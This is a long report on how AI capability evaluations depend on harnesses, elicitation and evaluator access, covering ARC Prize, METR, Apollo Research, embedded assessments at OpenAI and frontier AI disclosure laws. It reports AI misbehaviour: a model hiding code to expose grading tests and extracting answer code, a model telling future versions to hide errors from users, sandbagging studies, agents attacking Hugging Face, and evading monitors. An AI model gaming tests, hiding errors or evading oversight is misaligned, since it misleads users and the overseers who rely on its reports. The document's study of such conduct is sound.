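François Chollet of ARC Prize accepted much of this when he allowed general settings that every API user can choose. According to The Decoder, he still rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He sees "a potential parity issue" in companies offering different settings but considers it acceptable.

### Different questions

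The scores below are invented, but they show how two evaluators can both be right about which model is better:

| Invented scores, per cent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same minimal harness for both | 50 | 55 |
| Each developer's own harness | 80 | 70 |
| Best harness anyone could build | 85 | 90 |

A researcher comparing what the models can do unaided will prefer B, while a customer who plans to use the developers' products will prefer A. Someone assessing misuse needs the bottom row, because an attacker can use any harness that works. In the notation of the training formula, the rows are J(θ; h₀), where h₀ is the shared harness; J(θ; h_dev), where h_dev is the developer's harness; and the maximum of J(θ; h) over every harness h that an attacker could build. Neither ARC Prize's position nor OpenAI's provides that maximum.

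In September 2026, ARC Prize decided to publish results from both its Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. In its testing policy, it says the two "answer different evaluation questions" and promises to report their results separately, with a label on each. It also promises to declare any tools and publish its configuration files and game replays. This seems the right decision, though an expensive one. At list prices, the twelve runs of Astra on the Semi-Private set cost about $358,500.

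### What a neutral harness can miss

At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6 per cent on puzzle games under the Standard harness and 98.4 per cent under the Adapter. The same could happen in a test of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks. If a safety rule required stronger safeguards above 50 per cent, the model would fall below the threshold under the neutral harness, even though anyone could raise it far above 50 per cent by turning on two documented settings.

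Neutral harnesses don't always understate ability this badly, since METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own general scaffolds. But even a harness that keeps all the right information can stop the model too early. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in March 2026 that tests with modest computing limits understate what models can do in cybersecurity. It has since tested models with large computing budgets on software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare. The Decoder reports that success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 per cent with more computing, and that newer models gained more than older ones.

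That last finding is a problem for anyone who keeps test conditions fixed to track progress. If the same token budget holds back newer models more than older ones, progress will look slower than it is. But AISI notes that raising the budget past some point means paying for tokens that no longer improve the estimate.

### What the lab's harness costs

An evaluator who uses the developer's harness needs the developer's help. Chollet mentioned "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models, especially with compaction. A developer that advises on the setup could keep suggesting changes until the score improves. ARC Prize tries to prevent this with a policy that tells companies its tests are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of tuning.

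Even a harness that anyone can download may need changes before a test. When METR ran Claude Code and Codex, it added messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left and made the software retry requests that timed out. METR also read transcripts of tasks where the products had done surprisingly badly, and found that some apparent failures were correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

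Outside evaluators may also be unable to inspect parts of the developer's harness. ARC Prize describes the Adapter as preserving an "opaque reasoning state (which we don't see)". With GPT-5.6, for instance, the tester's software sends back the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers restore the associated reasoning. The model can continue from its earlier thoughts, but the tester can't read them. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only its visible notes.

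This makes it harder to find out why the model succeeded, although the score is still valid because the moves that won the game are on record. In an earlier test, ARC Prize read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and noticed that the model was using the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt never mentioned it. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a good deal of ARC-AGI material. An evaluator can't make that kind of check without reading the reasoning. The obstacle is the developer's policy, since OpenAI was able to give METR access to Sol's raw reasoning.

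Publishing two scores can also lead readers to compare the wrong pair. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which makes Astra look almost 13 times better, while the like-for-like scores differ by a factor of 8. TNW published the mismatched figures and admits that a follow-up article also described Astra as reaching human parity on the same basis. ARC Prize's finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels also comes from the Adapter.

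ARC Prize had published both scores on launch day. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), a short blog post from that day, gave both scores with their costs and explained in a sentence what the Adapter preserves. Labels on a results page help only readers who visit the page, and a journalist may copy the highest score without its label.

### Recovering ability that a test misses

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers some help with the bottom row of the invented table. It distinguishes between possessing an ability and exhibiting it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, even if the tester never finds that prompt. The prompt can't supply the ability itself. For example, a model that translates French with a dictionary in its prompt hasn't shown that it knows French.

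To study how well hidden ability can be measured, the researchers trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the model's full performance without the password and compared the result with its performance when given the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam required a few hundred examples. When the researchers could only grade attempts, reinforcement learning often worked, provided that the model already made some reasonable attempts. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many there were.

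These experiments are more than two years old and used small models. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that this kind of training doesn't show what a model could gain from tools or an agent scaffold.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, two of which hid their ability on some tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. After 160 hours of work without being allowed to train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. After a further 80 hours in which it could train them, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than guessing. Prompting did not reliably reveal the hidden ability, but training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both models that were hiding it.

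The team still did badly because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too. That is a serious problem for catching deception but a smaller one for estimating the most a model can do, because the evaluator can report the higher score. However, demonstrations from other tasks didn't work, and Taylor and colleagues warn that artificially locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its ability for its own reasons.

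Both methods require training the model, which an outsider with ordinary access to a closed model often can't do. Such an outsider can still change the prompts, tools, harness and budget, which can greatly affect an agent's performance. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with much more. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. It also works from a checklist of good practice.

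The password experiments are only a partial guide. An agent may fail because its harness discarded an observation or stopped it too soon, and more demonstrations can't restore the lost observation. The rule about dictionaries is also too strict for questions of misuse. If a harness includes a ready-made program for finding security holes, evaluators learn less about the model from the result, but an attacker would willingly use such a program.

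### Eleven hours or more than 270

The scoring rule can change a result as much as the harness does. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. On METR's ReAct harness, Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to grade it. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

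METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The same attempts can produce very different results depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose the model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 40 per cent (two out of five) if the tester excludes the attempts that involved cheating. Only counting cheating as success puts the rate above one half, which suggests a time horizon longer than 20 hours.

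Each way of scoring cheating has a defect. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as success credits the model with software work it didn't do, although the exploit may itself take considerable skill. Long tasks are the most informative for a model this capable, but excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of them, which explains why the interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

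METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and of the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The choice of harness therefore can't be judged separately from the treatment of cheating. A different prompt might have produced fewer disputed attempts and a narrower range.

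### The minimum to report

Developers' own figures can be just as hard to interpret. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. A revised cybersecurity score for Sol reflected a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI defended late changes as routine, because the checkpoint, configuration, harness and grading are all still changing just before a launch, but he thought companies should explain any revision.

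Academic papers can have the same problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits published evaluations for the information readers need to place a claim about a model's ability among different models and elicitation methods. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* concludes that "model name" is an incomplete unit of comparison.

Seven details would let a reader tell whether two scores are comparable. The right-hand column fills them in for Astra's 99.9 per cent, using what ARC Prize has published:

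| Detail | What the evaluator should state | Astra's 99.9 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Exact version of the model and its reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra at high effort, with no dated version in the results post |
| Harness version | Name, version and any local changes | Provider Adapter, documented in an open repository |
| Context handling | What the model keeps between steps, and whether the tester can read it | Retained reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and compaction |
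| Tools | Everything the model can call | None, under ARC Prize's default policy |
| Budget | The limit on tokens, money, time or actions, and the amount used | $18,817 spent; the benchmark's rules stop a level at five times the human median number of actions |
| Number of attempts | How many runs, and how the tester combined them | One run |
| Scoring rule | How results become a score, including the treatment of cheating | Human actions divided by the model's, then squared, with more weight on later levels |

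Because ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to the model's, a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline to finish a level gets 25 per cent for it. A model can therefore solve many levels inefficiently and still get a low score. Relying on a single run matters most when differences are small. Astra scored 99.9 per cent at high effort and 98.6 at maximum effort, and without repeated runs nobody can tell whether the extra effort hurt or the difference was chance.

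## What access do outside evaluators get to unreleased models?

An evaluator can report these details only for a model it can run. Before release, the developer decides which version outsiders receive, when, and for how long. Evaluators have usually had a short time with a nearly finished checkpoint just before launch. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company and examine earlier stages of development as well, though with less access than its chief executive had promised in September.

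### The usual test before release

OpenAI writes in *strengthening safety with external testing* that, since GPT-4, outside groups have tested early checkpoints of its models before deployment, using their own methods. For GPT-5, their tests covered long independent work, deception, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive cybersecurity. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), which collects developers' answers about their safety practices, includes OpenAI's statement that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

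An "early" checkpoint can still come late in training. Apollo Research, which has assessed several of OpenAI's models, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint, shortly before general release.

METR got more access than that for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning and the "railfree" version, whose name suggests that OpenAI had removed some safeguards. Evaluators need such a version because a refusal can look like inability. If a model refuses six of ten hacking tasks and solves the other four, its score of 40 per cent is only a lower bound on its ability. Apollo Research assessed Sol too, for deception, scheming and sabotage. In its summary in *Scheming research*, it mentions a comparison with pre-release checkpoints, which can show whether a behaviour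 increased or decreased during training.

TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an earlier case, from 2025, in which OpenAI gave a government tester variants of its models with some safeguards removed. The tester, the UK's AISI, also received prototypes and internal policy documents. AISI was testing the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The two sides met weekly, and AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. This ongoing exchange gave OpenAI time to retrain models and change its policies before the work ended.

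The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which it used to learn how the system was built. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI later found two security flaws in the released product. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with a method of misleading the model, and the attack worked about half the time. A test of the weights alone would have missed this attack, since part of the weakness was in the software around the model.

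### What a late test misses

Apollo's first objection to final-checkpoint testing is that a model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and Apollo argues that a test just before release could not have caught the problem. Its second objection is that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and an evaluator who receives only the model can't check those. Its third is that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

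Testing a model just before release also reveals little about the gap between internal and public models. An evaluator who gets a model two weeks before launch can measure how capable it is, but can't tell from testing how long the developer's staff have been using it or whether they have already moved on to a better one.

OpenAI gave outside evaluators closer access in a 2026 pilot, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building. They found several weaknesses in the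 system. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The publication terms let OpenAI remove sensitive information from the summary and barred METR and Redwood from independently disclosing what the company had removed.

METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and had even less time for it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators first had two days on site and were then invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often lacked key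 details or were wrong and overconfident. Evaluators can therefore lack the time to read the transcripts of an incident even when they have access to all of them.

### From the pledges to the agreements

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded outside evaluators with the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would do the same, with "employee-like access".

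Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for such work, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. The assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff kept to its conditions, and whether training rewards deception or getting round restrictions. The principles cover training and internal deployment as well as release. But developers would have time to fix problems before the assessors published, and could request redactions.

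The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as interpreting the clause on outsiders to mean that it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could keep that promise with a much narrower assessment than Altman had offered on 12 September. According to Mowshowitz on his blog thezvi, OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's pledge when it announced its agreements in November.

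The evaluators had meanwhile set out what they wanted. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October, the group listed four claims that a developer should be able to defend:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
- strong tests find no tendency to do so;
- the model never tried it during internal deployment;
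- monitors would detect reasoning that led towards it.

METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour in the same month. According to the proposal, quoted in Mother Jones, outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This access would include the training code. METR's wording is more precise than Altman's, because employees of a large company don't all have the same access.

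### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These four research organisations study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. At OpenAI, they mainly study alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | Length | Subject | Models and records |
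|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Not reported | What happens inside models during training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Not reported | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run |
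| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents |

Apollo Research is embedding six researchers at OpenAI to assess AI safety. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides their work into four questions that Apollo had published in October. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that they can see relevant code and data sets, query intermediate checkpoints, and read the results of reinforcement learning runs along with the available reasoning and rewards. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

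OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and one on the remaining questions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentioned that an earlier training run rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, but Apollo couldn't find that in the records and OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, readers would learn at most that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and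 how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

Transluce has published the terms of its access in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on site and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also run some of their own tests, each of which OpenAI must approve in advance. OpenAI decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the foundation behind the company.

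Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results on internal-only models. The committee will receive the complete version, so OpenAI's board may learn about an unreleased model's behavior that the public can't read about. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment in early 2027. OpenAI expects it to last about eight weeks and to cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

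METR's work covers a single training run. Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mowshowitz quotes, that this arrangement is "less expansive" than what METR proposed. The two have agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

Goodfire studies the computations inside models, and its task resembles technical support more than an audit. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs, correct unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down.

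Apollo's and Transluce's terms improve on the summer's terms because both evaluators can tell readers when redactions or refusals affected their conclusions. Readers can then know whether an evaluator found no problem or was unable to look, even without seeing the missing evidence.

### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz says the same of all four agreements, though he welcomes them and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He also complains that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments.

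Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. This is consistent with the parts of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, where OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce "researchers who can provide context" but lists no such contact for METR. Von Arx also objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She thinks employees help assessors find blind spots, and that assessors lose much of this help if they can speak only to approved people.

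Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed accused it of retreating from Altman's promise. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that outside assessors were negotiating small improvements in access the week he left, and that he had asked colleagues why they were discussing this at all after Altman's commitment.

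The published terms support the dismissed researchers' main point, so it doesn't depend on trusting them. The researchers are in a dispute with their former employer, and Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. He worries that this will make other employees reluctant to speak even to approved assessors.

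Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, was less critical. He called METR's part "extremely narrow" but considered the agreements reasonable collaborations and a good first step if broader ones follow.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they have access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. CNA notes that companies worry evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals.

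The lack of a standard explains why each agreement has different terms, but not why OpenAI promised employee-like access and then offered less. Evaluators can also build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will follow in documenting its working conditions. Concern about leaks better justifies company devices and supervised offices, which OpenAI already requires, than keeping assessors away from particular employees inside the building.

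An employee who searches the company's messages may come across a training problem that nobody mentioned. But an assessor with access to an agreed set of records must first suspect the problem, then request the evidence and wait for OpenAI to decide whether to provide it.

The disagreement became public in early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of reducing the whole assessment to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. According to Chen, assessors have access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and its monitors, they can contact staff, and Apollo can ask for more. He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence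 the decision in public while talks continued.

Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell how much of the dispute is about a refusal and how much is about a slow start. The agreements, as Mowshowitz quotes them, promised Apollo selected models and checkpoints, in the plural, even in the first stage of its work. If Meinke's description is accurate, the initial access is narrower than that. Nightingale expects that the limits on access will probably force Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also describes this as a possible result of the limits.

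Anthropic pledged first, but OpenAI seems to have been the first to act on a pledge, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, published in November. Critics are therefore judging OpenAI partly on terms it disclosed, while Anthropic's pledge had not yet led to comparable terms to criticise. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House accord, but the reports on OpenAI's agreements describe no embedded programme at any of them.

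### What could the assessors learn about interaction patterns?

The disputed training run used reinforcement learning, so an assessor with its records could answer questions about interaction patterns that OpenAI's announcements leave open:

| Question | Record that could answer it | Assessors likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train with its earlier reasoning available? | Complete rollouts, showing the context at each step | Apollo, METR and perhaps Transluce |
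| Did the reward also train the model's summaries? | Training code, including the mask that selects which tokens count | Apollo, if OpenAI considers the code relevant |
| When did the model learn to use the pattern? | Checkpoints from different points in the run | Apollo and METR |
| How far is an unreleased model ahead of released ones? | The same capability tests on both | Apollo and Transluce have both kinds of model, but neither has this as its question |

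Checkpoints are especially useful because they permit a rough version of the two-by-two experiment. An assessor could run an early and a late checkpoint of the same model, each with compaction on and off. Suppose the early one scores 20 per cent without compaction and 30 with it, and the late one scores 35 and 65. Compaction was worth 10 points at first and 30 later, so its value grew by

(65 − 35) − (30 − 20) = 20 points

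These scores are invented. In a real run, other training could account for part of the increase, and the early checkpoint may already have learned compaction by imitating examples before reinforcement learning began. Still, the comparison would be much more informative than OpenAI's published results for Sol, which cover only the finished model.

Training records could also show whether a developer had trained a model on something close to a test. TecnoAndroid cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, on tests of whether a model resists being shut down. He argued that only training data and evaluation logs can show whether the developer trained the model to do well on such a test. The same records would show whether a high score on a test of long tasks came from practice in that test's harness.

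The agreed questions are about alignment and monitoring. UA.News reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods, so a study of how much compaction improves performance would probably fall outside its remit. METR has more freedom within its one run and can do experiments that try to bring out certain behaviour. Those experiments are meant to find misalignment, though, and METR would have little reason to measure the model's performance with each context feature turned off.

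Some overlap is likely, because a pattern can create an alignment problem. UA.News and TecnoAndroid both mention OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began to leave instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Neither outlet reports where Sol left them. A compaction summary is one obvious place, since the model writes it for its own later use. If the final reward also trains the summary, as in the method of Li and colleagues, then when a rollout scores well because the model hid an error, training will reinforce a summary that told it to do so. To judge whether training encouraged this, Apollo would have to find out how OpenAI applies rewards to the summaries, and would therefore learn a good deal about OpenAI's training on compaction.

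The public might not learn about a training method that rivals lack from Apollo's report, because OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and such a method is an obvious candidate. Transluce faces the clearest restriction. It could not publish the result even if its tests happened to show that the internal-only model was far more capable than the released ones.

An earlier METR exercise examined capability more directly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR used tests of public models as well. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, independently of any release, so that it could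 cover models a company never intends to sell.

METR could estimate the internal-public gap directly because it had both internal and public models and a fixed date for comparing them. But the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so they had some control over how much of any gap the public would see. METR's list of what it was given also doesn't include training rollouts or a series of checkpoints, so it could not have told how much of the gap came from training on interaction patterns.

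## What do law and current practice require developers to disclose?

METR and the embedded assessors depend on agreements that developers are free to refuse, but the law sets minimum requirements that apply without developers' consent. The main laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315, and the European Union's AI Act. The EU Act is accompanied by a Code of Practice, which sets out how developers who sign it will meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. All four laws cover internal use in some way, but the three state laws require a public report on a model only when outsiders get access to it.

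### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed on 29 September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning counts towards this total, so a model whose original training took 8 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the law if later reinforcement learning took another 3 × 10²⁵. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

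A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, meaning when it makes the model available to a third party. The company's own staff aren't a third party, so internal use alone doesn't require a report. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count as deployment either, so OpenAI can let Apollo Research examine an unreleased model without publishing a report on it. A limited release to customers counts, because the law sets no minimum number of users. On this reading, OpenAI deployed GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, when only selected organisations could use it.

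The transparency report covers basics such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish this information in a system card. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The law therefore doesn't require a developer to publish how well a model does office work or mathematics.

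Two other duties cover internal use. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it handles the risk that an internally used model gets around its controls. The framework describes procedures and needn't name any internal model.

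The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Because the duty covers "any assessment", the company has nothing to send about a checkpoint it hasn't assessed. But it can't just stop assessing, because the law requires it to follow its own framework.

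The public can't obtain these summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records act, as shown in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). According to a legislative analysis, the California Legislature made the summaries confidential late in the bill's passage and removed risk assessments of internal models from its public disclosure requirements. It also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

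Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as one only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

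### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's code page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word. The definitions of a frontier model and of deployment are the same, and so are the contents of the transparency report and the phrase about extensive internal use. Summaries on internal use are again confidential. The differences mostly give officials more to work with:

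- A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the state office's agreement. In California the developer only has to inform the office.
- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days.
- The office may pass summaries on internal use to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's clause on passing on reports mentions only incident reports and employees' complaints.
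- The office's annual report, due from 2028, may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets or endanger security.

New York also requires developers to identify themselves. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. Because the rule covers development, it applies to internal frontier models that a large developer trains in New York and never releases.

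### Illinois' SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two state laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover risks from internal use, and a transparency report is due before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also submit periodic summaries on internal use, according to BillTrack50.

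The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a requirement for an annual audit by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, since the earlier laws rely on documents that developers write themselves. The act includes rules on what auditors can access and on publishing the results. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 1 January 2028. Until then, the act gives outsiders little beyond what California's law already provides.

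### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a few weeks after the European Union published the Code. Whether they cover internal use depends on the Act's distinction between a model and a system, which Kwon and Casper (2026) examine in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The Act applies to an AI system when a company puts it "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use". For a general-purpose model, however, the Act refers only to placing it on the market, which a company doesn't seem to do if it keeps the model to itself.

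Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. This excludes a checkpoint that is only stored on a server, but probably includes one that the company has connected to tools through a harness and is using to work on its own code. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most models that companies actively use internally. But a developer could contest this, because recitals only guide the interpretation of an EU law and can't create duties on their own.

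The Act exempts testing and development before a system goes into service. It also exempts systems made for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim the second exemption for an agent that helps to train its next model. Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption shouldn't apply, because the agent is helping to make a commercial product.

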